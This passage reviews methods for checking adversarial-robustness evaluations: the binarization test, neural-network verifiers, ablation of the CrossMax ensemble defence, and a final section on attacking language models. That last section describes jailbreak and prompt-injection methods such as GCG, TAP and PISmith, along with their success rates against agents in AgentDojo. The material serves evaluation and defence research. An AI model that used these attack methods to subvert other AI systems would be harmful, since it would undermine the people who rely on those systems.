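Pintor and colleagues chose most of their cases because earlier work had already shown the evaluations to be wrong, so their results are better evidence that the indicators can diagnose a known failure than that they will find an unknown one. They compare the method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none. For instance, an attack may have clear gradients, converge smoothly and settle on an image that does not fool the model, showing no sign of failure even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget.

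### The binarization test

The direct way to test whether an attack misses adversarial examples is to run it where one certainly exists. Removing the perturbation budget ensures this, but may make the task far easier than the real one. Zimmermann and colleagues' binarization test instead plants an adversarial example within the original budget, in a model that shares nearly all its layers with the defence.

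Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, written f*, and a last layer. The extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer takes weighted sums of those numbers to score the classes. The test keeps the extractor and replaces the last layer. In the standard setting, the evaluator does the following for each test image x:

1. Sample 999 inner points, which are random variations of x that use at most 95% of the budget ε. Add x itself to this group.
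2. Sample one boundary point that uses the whole budget, with every colour value moved up or down by exactly ε.
3. Pass all these images through f* to get their features.
4. Train a new last layer g that answers "0" for every inner point and "1" for the boundary point. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
5. Join the two parts into a new classifier, h(x) = g(f*(x)). It answers "0" for x and "1" for the boundary point, so the boundary point is an adversarial example within the budget.
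6. Run the original attack on h, starting from x, and record whether it finds any input within the budget that gets the answer "1".
7. Try a similar number of random points within the budget and record whether any of them gets the answer "1".

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack must score at least 0.95 to pass. Every image has an adversarial example by construction, so the true robust accuracy of these classifiers is zero and the attack's miss rate is one minus the score.

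The classifier that rounds its input to the nearest eighth shows why this works. Suppose x = 0.42, the budget is 0.1, and the inner points lie between 0.41 and 0.43, a narrower band than in the standard setting. The inner points all round to 0.375, while the boundary point 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so a new last layer can separate the two groups with a threshold halfway between those values. PGD starts at 0.42, where the gradient is zero, so it never moves. Random guessing succeeds about 41% of the time, because every point above 0.4375 rounds to 0.5. An attack that does worse than random guessing has clearly failed, and the evaluator learns this without knowing how to break the original defence. Replacing the gradient of the rounding step with 1, as BPDA does, lets PGD pass the test.

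Zimmermann and colleagues tested 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images for each. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 with stronger attacks, which agrees with the test's results. The other two are more interesting because nobody had yet shown that their evaluations were wrong.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues (2021) with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted adversarial example in 24 out of 25 images. Zimmermann and colleagues then read the code and found a mistake in how it handled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using running statistics. Those statistics should stay fixed after training, but they changed during the attack, which altered the model's behaviour. After keeping the statistics fixed and raising the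 number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues got a perfect test score of 1.0. The same attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to about 1%.

The other was a defence by Yang and colleagues (2020) that detects and rejects adversarial examples. An attack on such a defence has to fool the classifier and evade the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test. In the regular version, they chose a boundary point that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an input that the detector rejects. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

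#### Two bad evaluations that passed

Two of the 13 original attacks passed although their evaluations were flawed.

One evaluation, of an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision, used a sound attack incorrectly. The code made the attack move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could push it back to the right answer and so raise the measured robust accuracy. The test cannot reveal this mistake because the new classifier is always correct on the original image, so the predicted and true labels are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to an integration bug in software, where a component works on its own but the surrounding program calls it incorrectly.

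The other case was Feature Scatter, one of the two training methods for which AutoAttack had cut PGD's result to 39%. Here the test was too easy, because random guessing found an adversarial example for more than 75% of the images even after Zimmermann and colleagues raised the number of inner points to 9,999. A high score was therefore little evidence that an attack was strong enough.

#### Setting the difficulty

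The evaluator can adjust the test's difficulty in three ways. Adding inner points makes it harder, because the new last layer has to output "0" over more of the space. Adding boundary points makes it easier, because each one is another planted adversarial example. Moving the new decision boundary closer to the boundary point makes the test harder, because it shrinks the region where the output is "1". Zimmermann and colleagues normally placed the decision boundary 99.9% of the way from the nearest inner point to the boundary point.

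Three attacks of known strength left one defence with robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test of attack strength became harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell along with that of random guessing, while the strongest attack's score stayed at 1.0. On an easy setting, the test could not have distinguished the three attacks.

A test can also be so hard that even a good attack fails, because the planted adversarial example is more difficult to find than the real ones. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack scores almost 1, then comparing that score with random guessing. Because evaluators can ease the test until their own attack passes, the gap between the attack's score and that of random guessing is more informative than the attack's score alone.

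#### Why a pass is not enough

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. One reason is integration bugs. Another is that the planted task differs from the real one. In the test, the attack has to cross a boundary drawn around a single image, whereas a real attack has to turn, say, a cat into something that the network classifies as a dog. An attack that does well on the planted task may therefore do badly on the real one. Random guessing is also a weak baseline in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so a mediocre attack can easily beat it.

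The test also cannot detect an obstacle in the model's last layer, because it replaces that layer. Some attacks fail only because a model's scores are very large or very small, so Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer to match the original range. If the original layer has an unusual form, they advise giving the new one the same form. Replacing DUCAT's twenty outputs with two ordinary ones would remove the dummy classes, and AutoAttack might then pass the test easily even though it fails on the real defence.

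An attack that fails the test can still find real adversarial examples, though it may miss others. For four of the 13 defences, the improved attack that broke the defence scored below 0.95. One of the four is an attack from AutoAttack's set used against Adversarial Interpolation, the other training method that AutoAttack reduced to 39%. The attack's low score is a reason to doubt that all of the remaining 39% is real robustness.

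All 13 original evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the experiment shows that the test catches most flawed evaluations (11 of 13). The experiment is less informative about how often a sound evaluation would fail the test.

### Replacing the attack with a proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the model's answer. If it succeeds, the strength of the attack no longer matters for that input.

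Verifiers work by calculating limits on what the network can output. Suppose an input x has the value 0.5 and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1. Let the network's margin, its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, be

m = x − 2.5 · ReLU(2x − 1),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network answers correctly as long as m is positive.

The quick method follows the range of allowed inputs through the calculation. Since x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 2.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. This lower bound is negative, so it does not prove robustness. It is also too low, because it combines the smallest x with the largest ReLU value, which never occur together.

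The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point the ReLU is 0, so m = x, which is at least 0.4. Above it the ReLU equals 2x − 1, so m = 2.5 − 4x, which is at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so no adversarial example exists within the budget.

The verifier calculates a limit called a certified bound. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative bound from the quick method is inconclusive. Exact verification keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. The number of cases can double with every ReLU in the network, so a network with 72 of them can have almost 5 × 10²¹ cases. Verifiers therefore need good bounds to rule out most cases without examining them individually.

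#### Checking a gain against proven distances

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and colleagues proved a 4.2-fold gain from adversarial training, and the same proofs show how accurately an attack had measured it. They began with an adversarial example found by a strong gradient attack and asked the verifier whether a closer one existed. By repeating the question at different distances, they narrowed the answer down to within 0.001. They did this for ten MNIST digits and nine wrong labels each, on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The verifier finished for both networks in 35 of the 90 cases, which gave these average distances:

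| | Found by the attack | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| Increase | 4.3-fold | 4.2-fold |

The attack overestimated the distance by a similar proportion on both networks, so hardly any of the measured gain came from the attack becoming weaker. Ideally, an evaluator would make this comparison for every defence.

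The 35 cases may not be typical, since the verifier had finished for 81 of the 90 on the adversarially trained network but only 38 on the ordinary one. Across all 90, the closest adversarial examples that Carlini and colleagues found were on average 0.061 away for the ordinary network and 0.203 away for the adversarially trained one, or 3.3 times as far. However, many of those distances are not proven minimums.

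The proofs also show why repeating an attack is a poor test of its strength. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found, because the gradient had at first led away from it. Restarting the attack from random points did not help much. When an attack did badly for one wrong label, it also tended to do badly for other labels on the same image.

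Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *E-Globe*, they expressed the network without approximation as an optimisation problem, and solving it gave markedly smaller margins than PGD did.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an annual competition between verifiers. A deliberately simple entry, which searched with PGD, found 1,007 inputs that violated the property under test, while the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. Some of the competition's problems are designed to defeat PGD, so the difference of 175 is not an estimate of PGD's usual miss rate.

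#### Certified accuracy has the opposite bias

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model answers correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists within the budget. It can be too low but not too high, so the true value lies between two numbers that researchers can obtain:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Comparing certified accuracies can mislead in the same way as comparing attack results. A model that is harder to verify than another will have a lower certified accuracy even if the two are equally robust.

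Ladner and colleagues give figures that show the size of this problem for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. In the table, the undecided images are those on which it ran out of time. The last column adds them to the certified accuracy to give the highest possible value of the true robust accuracy. All figures are percentages.

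| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 2/255, standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| Budget 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| Budget 8/255, standard width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| Budget 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |

At the smaller budget, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the verifier timed out more than twice as often on the wide network, and the ranges overlap so much that the wide network could be more robust.

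Training for provability also lowers accuracy on clean images. With a budget of 8/255, the standard network classifies only 57% of them correctly. The older network of Mądry and colleagues classified about 87% correctly, and 44% under AutoAttack with the same budget, though without a proof.

#### How large a network can be

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues wrote that verifiers could handle networks of a few hundred units. Verifiers have since improved a great deal. In the main part of the 2026 verification competition, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, although many of these involve very small networks.

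The most relevant problems for adversarial robustness are those in which an attacker can change every pixel of an image. The competition includes 400 of them on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, with a time limit of 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN failed on 209 problems in the whole competition, so it settled at least 191 of these 400. A few million parameters is therefore a reasonable estimate of the network size that current verifiers can handle for this kind of problem, at least with small perturbation budgets. For vision transformers, a newer design that is harder to verify, the competition's networks have only about 70,000 parameters and the perturbation budget is 1/255.

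The number of parameters alone can be misleading. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but some of the 18 problems about it let the attacker change just one pixel. Another has up to 68 million parameters but takes only five numbers as input. The task closest to language uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. It receives each sentence as 30 numbers computed by a language model, and the proof does not cover that language model.

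Carlini and colleagues suggest getting around the size limit by applying the defence to a network small enough to verify. They argue that a defence that does not work on a large dataset probably won't work on a small one either, so the small test should expose it. This is plausible when the defence has an identifiable masking step, such as rounding, which would be present at any size. It is less convincing when masking develops during training, because a small network may not develop it. A proof on a small network shows that a defence can produce real robustness, but does not guarantee that it will in a large one.

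#### Verifiers need positive controls too

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a test for verifiers that is much like the binarization test. It consists of networks trained to give wrong answers on 206 planted inputs while resisting ordinary attacks everywhere else. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness around one of these inputs must contain a mistake. The test exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

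The competition has since adopted problems of this type. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), every such problem in the 2025 edition had a planted counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

For most other problems, the organisers do not know the right answer. They accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. In 2026 they recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one, while a new tool called Agate had 955, partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. Rounding is another complication, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers when they run networks. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each verifier to output its full proof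 so that a separate program can check it.

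## Does a component protect the model or only hinder the attack?

A failed binarization test shows that an attack is missing adversarial examples, but not which part of the defence is causing this. To find out, evaluators remove parts of the defence and attack what remains. One well-documented case is the defence described in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). It had done well under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, and attacks on it produced pictures that people could recognise, which seemed to rule out gradient masking.

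### How the defence works

The defence first copies the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It scales the copies back to full size and stacks them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this idea from the constant small movements of the human eye.

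The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer, so that every layer makes its own prediction. When an attack made the last layer predict "car" for a picture of a dog, most earlier layers still predicted "dog". An attack on one layer cut that layer's accuracy to zero, but among the other layers it mainly affected those nearby.

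A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions:

1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all of its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median score across the predictors (or the second or third highest). The class with the highest result is the answer.

In this invented example, an attack on a picture of a cat has fooled one layer out of three:

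| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 (fooled) | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Mean of the layers | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The mean gives "car" because of one extreme score, while CrossMax gives "cat". If the attacker raises the extreme score from 15 to 20, the CrossMax results do not change.

This could be real protection, since one fooled layer can no longer determine the answer. It could also be masking, because the gradient with respect to that layer's score is now zero. If the attacker works on the other layers, a different layer can start to supply the median, and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker" and count it as a strength of the method.

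With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best model without adversarial training kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard, which relied on adversarial training, had 73.71% and 42.67%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan credited about 40 points of the CIFAR-10 result to the multiple resolutions, 10 to the intermediate layers and 20 to combining three such networks with CrossMax. This breakdown is correct only if every rise in measured robust accuracy is a rise in true robust accuracy. They later presented the defence at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop with the same headline figures.

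### Perturbations that people can recognise

Attacks on an ordinary classifier usually produce what looks like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their own model with a very large budget of 128/255, the attack changed a pear into two apples and a cloud into a snowy mountain. Attacks that started from a plain grey image produced recognisable objects. An ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one both classified an "apple" made this way as an apple. Apples made by attacking either of those two classifiers were classified as apples only by the one attacked.

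This looks like strong evidence against masking. A masked gradient should be zero or meaningless, but if following a gradient can produce a picture of an apple, that gradient contains information about apples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually produce changes that people can interpret.

Earlier research gave them some reason to think so. Researchers had seen recognisable perturbations in adversarially trained networks. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the opposite direction. They trained classifiers to have gradients that point towards images of the target class, without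 showing them any attacked images, and the classifiers became more robust. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reported that more robust models generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients used to reconstruct their training data.

But a general tendency across models is weak evidence of how robust a particular model is. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect gradients and accuracy differently. Ganz and colleagues note that the perceptual alignment of gradients has no numerical measure, so researchers judge it by eye.

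Recognisable gradients have also been found in a model with little robustness. ME-Net is a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked its classifier without the deletion and reconstruction. The gradients were highly interpretable, but accuracy under attack was only about 10%.

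An attack can produce recognisable perturbations and still miss others that would fool the model. For example, an attack that follows the gradient can make an image look more like an apple over a distance of 128/255, yet miss a noise-like perturbation within 8/255 that changes the model's answer.

### Removing CrossMax

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-examined a defence that uses randomness and combines several predictions. They first plotted the loss surface, which shows how the loss changes as the image changes, with the randomness on, with it off, and with the loss averaged over many runs. If randomness alone makes the surface rough, turning it off or averaging over it should make the surface smooth. Any roughness that remains must come from a fixed part of the defence. They concluded that both the randomness and the way the defence combines predictions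 cause severe gradient masking.

Next they ran the binarization test. The attack found the planted adversarial example in 60% of cases, far below the 95% needed to pass.

They then replaced CrossMax with an ordinary mean, and the robustness disappeared. The high score therefore depended on CrossMax, which could have produced it either by protecting the model or by hindering the attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had run a similar experiment and drawn the opposite conclusion. Under attack, their CIFAR-100 model, which had some adversarial training, was 57.81% accurate with CrossMax, 48.44% with a mean that kept CrossMax's first subtraction step, and 40.62% with a plain mean. They argued that removing CrossMax would have reduced accuracy much more if it had been masking gradients.

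That argument would work if CrossMax were the only possible source of masking. But the model's random noise and shifts remained after CrossMax was removed and could have kept the score high. A removal test is only informative if the attack works properly on the simplified model.

### Transferring the attack back

Zhang and colleagues separated the two explanations by computing adversarial examples on the version that uses the mean instead of CrossMax, then applying them to the full defence. If CrossMax protects the model, the full defence should resist most of these examples. If CrossMax only hinders the search for adversarial examples, these should still work, because they were found without it. They fooled the full defence more often than examples computed on it directly.

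A smaller experiment in Keller Jordan's code repository *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* shows the logic more clearly. Jordan trained ten ordinary networks and combined them into two ensembles, one with CrossMax and one in the standard way. He then ran PGD against each ensemble and tested both ensembles on both sets of adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Examples computed on | CrossMax ensemble | Standard ensemble |
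|---|---|---|
| CrossMax ensemble | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Standard ensemble | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The results depend almost entirely on which ensemble Jordan used to compute the examples, and hardly at all on which ensemble classified them. The standard ensemble has almost no robustness (bottom row), yet it correctly classified 78.4% of the examples computed using the CrossMax ensemble (top right), so those examples were weak.

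Jordan notes that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported only about 17% for an ensemble of this type, probably because their attack was stronger than PGD and could partly overcome the masking. The experiment used CrossMax without the multiple resolutions or intermediate layers, so it did not test whether those parts add robustness.

A successful transfer is conclusive evidence of weakness if the examples stay within the budget, because each one is an adversarial example for the full defence, however the evaluator found it. A failed transfer is much weaker evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues warn that transfer attacks are often weak, even between two networks of the same design trained from different starting points, and that the best typically succeed less than half the time. Transfer attacks work well when the two models are nearly identical, as they were here. The simplified version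 had the same trained weights as the full defence and differed only in how it combined the predictions.

Having found the cause, Zhang and colleagues built stronger attacks in steps. These are the percentages of accuracy that remained, from their corrected results:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| First improvement | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Second improvement | 32.6 | 22.2 |
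| Third improvement | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Final attack | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Better of two attacks for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The figures come from 100 images and ten runs. With so few images, sampling error alone could put the final CIFAR-10 figure off by about six points in either direction, which is small compared with the 51-point fall. The model started below the headline 72% because Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version from a public demonstration notebook.

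### A mistake in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation reported even lower final accuracies, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, but the attack that produced them had exceeded its perturbation budget.

Fort (2025) explained the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each limited to a change of 8/255, but the code measured each later round's change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds could in principle bring it to 160/255. A change of 83/255 was plainly visible.

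Fort found the problem in December 2024 after failing to reproduce the result, and the attack's designers quickly acknowledged it. They published a corrected version under a new title in 2025, with Schlarmann, Croce and Hein as additional authors. The 10.9% and 13.6% in the table are the final accuracies from that version.

The rule that measured robust accuracy can never be too low holds only if every attack counted as successful produced a genuine adversarial example. A bug that lets the attack exceed the perturbation budget can make a defence look less robust than it is, here by more than 13 points on CIFAR-100. Evaluators can catch this by checking that no pixel in the final image differs from the original by more than the budget allows.

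Fort also ran within-budget attacks on a stronger model, which used all 54 layers of its network. The model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a preliminary figure that Fort considers evidence of meaningful robustness. Fort may be right, but the figure is less than half of the original 48% and about half of the best adversarially trained model's 42.67%.

Fort also objects that some successful attacks may not be mistakes by the model. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. The model had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and the audience mostly agreed with it. If a change within the budget really makes a house look like a road, "road" is a reasonable answer, and counting it as an error understates robust accuracy.

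This is a fair criticism of the usual definition, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person sees. But two selected images cannot show how often such a change does. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may also find some of the originals hard to identify, especially when choosing from a short list. To measure this, researchers would have to show people a random sample of successful attacks alongside the unaltered images.

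### Comparing combined defences with adversarial training alone

Designers often add a new component to adversarial training and report that the combination is more robust than either part. To find out what the component contributes, an evaluator should compare the combination with adversarial training alone, using the same network for both and a suitable attack on each.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that adding light adversarial training raised their best model's adversarial accuracy from 71.88% to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.16% to 51.28% on CIFAR-100. They concluded that their method and adversarial training complement each other, but they did not report a result for an ordinary network with the same light adversarial training. They also trained on one-step attacks, and such training can itself cause gradient masking.

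In their 2018 case study, Athalye and colleagues made the comparison for several combined defences and found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. They also found that thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. There was a sign of this in its designers' own results, where the combined model had 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

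A defense can do worse than adversarial training alone without any masking. Cascade adversarial training, which showed no masking, had about 15% accuracy with a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for standard adversarial training. Its designers used a strong attack and reported the low figure themselves.

Two years later, most designers were already testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still found similar problems. They broke or substantially weakened all 13 defences they examined. Three of these defences combined a component with adversarial training. The figures are accuracy percentages on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

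| Component | Combined, original attack | Combined, stronger attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-winners-take-all | 50.0 | 0.16 | over 40 |
| ME-Net | 50 | 32 | over 40 |
| Mixup Inference | about 57 | 43.9 | 42.5 |

The "over 40" is Tramèr and colleagues' figure for ResNet-18, the network design used in the first two rows. Averaging the gradient better was enough to overcome the defences in both rows. They averaged it over 20,000 random points around the image at each step for K-winners-take-all, and over 40 random choices of deleted pixels for ME-Net.

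In both cases, the model was less robust with the component than with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think this happened because the attack used during training was too weak, which is the same explanation Athalye and colleagues gave for thermometer encoding.

Mixup Inference mixes the input with other images before classifying it. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, but averaging does not help much if each attack is ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran a single attack that included the mixing in every step. This left a gain of 1.4 points, and they expected that more steps or repetitions could reduce it further.

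Removing a component can also show that it helped, but not in the way its designers intended. Without adversarial training, the full ME-Net defence had 15% accuracy under attack, and its classifier alone had about 10%. That classifier had been trained on images with deleted and reconstructed pixels. Most of this small robustness seems to have come from that training, and deleting pixels from each new image added at most a few points.

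## What changes when the target is a language model?

An evaluator attacking an image classifier can use the gradient to shift every pixel slightly, then check the classifier's answer against a known label. Both steps are harder with a language model. Text consists of tokens, which the evaluator can swap but not shift slightly, and the gradient predicts poorly which swaps will help. A free-text reply has no label to check it against, so evaluators usually have another language model judge whether the attack worked. A low attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants, is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for an image classifier.

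Most of the research concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

### Searching over tokens

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹ ways to fill 30 positions, so the attacker needs some way to guide the search. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and a white-box attacker can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But the gradient predicts the effect of a small change in the numbers, and replacing a token changes them by a large amount.

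Suppose that a single number e represents each token and that the attacker wants to minimize the loss (e − 1)², which measures how far the model is from giving the desired reply. The current token is at 0, and the two possible replacements are at 1 and 4. The slope at 0 is −2, so a linear estimate from the gradient is that the loss will fall by 2 with the nearer token and by 8 with the farther one. In fact, the nearer token lowers the loss from 1 to 0, while the farther one raises it to 9. PGD would approach 1 in small steps and correct its direction on the way, but it can't do that here because there are no tokens between 0 and 1.

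The best-known white-box attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is less affected by a bad gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains that GCG uses the gradient only to propose swaps, then runs the model on a batch of them and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. A bad gradient wastes some of the candidates, but GCG can still find a good swap among the rest. In the example, GCG could try both tokens and would keep the right one.

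*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measures how much the gradient contributes to GCG's success. The tests used AgentDojo, an environment in which a language model acts as an agent, using tools to handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team messages. As a placebo control, the paper compares ordinary GCG with a version that uses random proposals but is otherwise identical. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the gradient-guided version in about 25%. The comparison covered only two of the four AgentDojo domains, so the random version's lead may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the gradient helped.

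Two warning signs from image research are harder to interpret when the target is a language model. Athalye and colleagues treated random sampling beating a gradient attack, or a black-box attack beating a white-box one, as a symptom of gradient masking. Both happened on Qwen3-4B without any defence. The black-box attack was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which a second language model writes injections and revises them in response to feedback. It succeeded in about 45% of trials across all four domains, compared with about 24% for GCG, a white-box gradient attack. The same pattern on a defended model would therefore not be enough to conclude that the defence masks gradients.

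A low success rate for GCG is also weaker evidence of robustness than the term "white-box" suggests. Hofer and colleagues ran it for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 candidates per run. If the gradient doesn't help the search, a failed run shows only that a random search of that size, improving one token at a time, found no solution.

The measured success rate also depends on how evaluators count attempts. Hofer and colleagues tested GPT-5, a leading model at the time. The best version of TAP succeeded in 4.7% of trials, but at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Under AutoAttack's rule, one success is enough, so the figure to report is 30%. Injections that GCG had computed on small open models succeeded against GPT-5 in under 1% of trials, so an evaluator who relied on these transfer attacks would have missed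 nearly all of the weakness.

### Test cases with a known solution

Researchers asked early on whether text attacks were strong enough. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two older attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies. The attacks could insert 30 tokens but made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. This low rate could mean either that the training had worked or that the attacks were weak.

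To find out which, they adapted the positive controls of Zimmermann and colleagues. An evaluator of image classifiers has to plant a weakness. With text, brute force can find one that already exists:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia as the fixed end of a prompt.
2. Put many short token sequences in front of it, one at a time, and record which token the model produces next. If there are too many sequences to try them all, try a million at random.
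3. Choose an output that occurs very rarely, about once in a million tries.
4. Ask the attack to find any sequence of the permitted length that produces this output.

For example, a model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but a few unusual openings make it produce a closing bracket instead. The output is harmless, but the evaluator knows that such openings exist, so an attack that finds none has missed them.

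Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of these tests on GPT-2, a small early language model. They let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution needed. The table shows the percentage of tests that each method solved.

| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 100 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times as many | 100 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times as many | 100 | 25.8 | 8.8 |
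| 10 times as many | 100 | 30.6 | 9.5 |

In tests on GPT-2, the better attack missed a known solution almost nine times out of ten, and more than two times out of three with ten times the tokens. Its low success rate against Vicuna was therefore not evidence that Vicuna was robust. GPT-2 had no safety training, but Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that fails on this easier target is unlikely to succeed on harder ones.

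Passing this test would have been weaker evidence than failing it, because brute force can only confirm solutions that are common enough for it to find. A solution that turns up once in a million random tries may still be much easier to find than the ones that matter on a well-defended model. The binarization test had the same problem with Feature Scatter.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept images as well as text. PGD works on images because pixels can change almost continuously, and it made every model they tested produce the chosen toxic text in every case. These chatbots convert the image into lists of numbers like those that represent tokens. The result therefore proves that some inputs to the language model produce toxic output, but not that any sequence of real tokens can do so. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed.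 In a talk from the same year, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) presented one that worked on Vicuna and on production chatbots. It followed the GCG procedure, which uses the gradient to propose token swaps and the true loss to choose among them.

### When the attack gets no signal

Other attacks, such as PISmith, use reinforcement learning to improve their injections based on how well earlier ones worked against the target. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) used PISmith to test a defence that trains an agent to behave as though an injection were absent. In AgentDojo, the defence had reduced the success rate of static attacks, which are written without reference to the defended model, from 39.5% to 1.0% on the open model Gemma-4-12B. PISmith's reward was "identically zero" for most of the combinations of model and defence tested.

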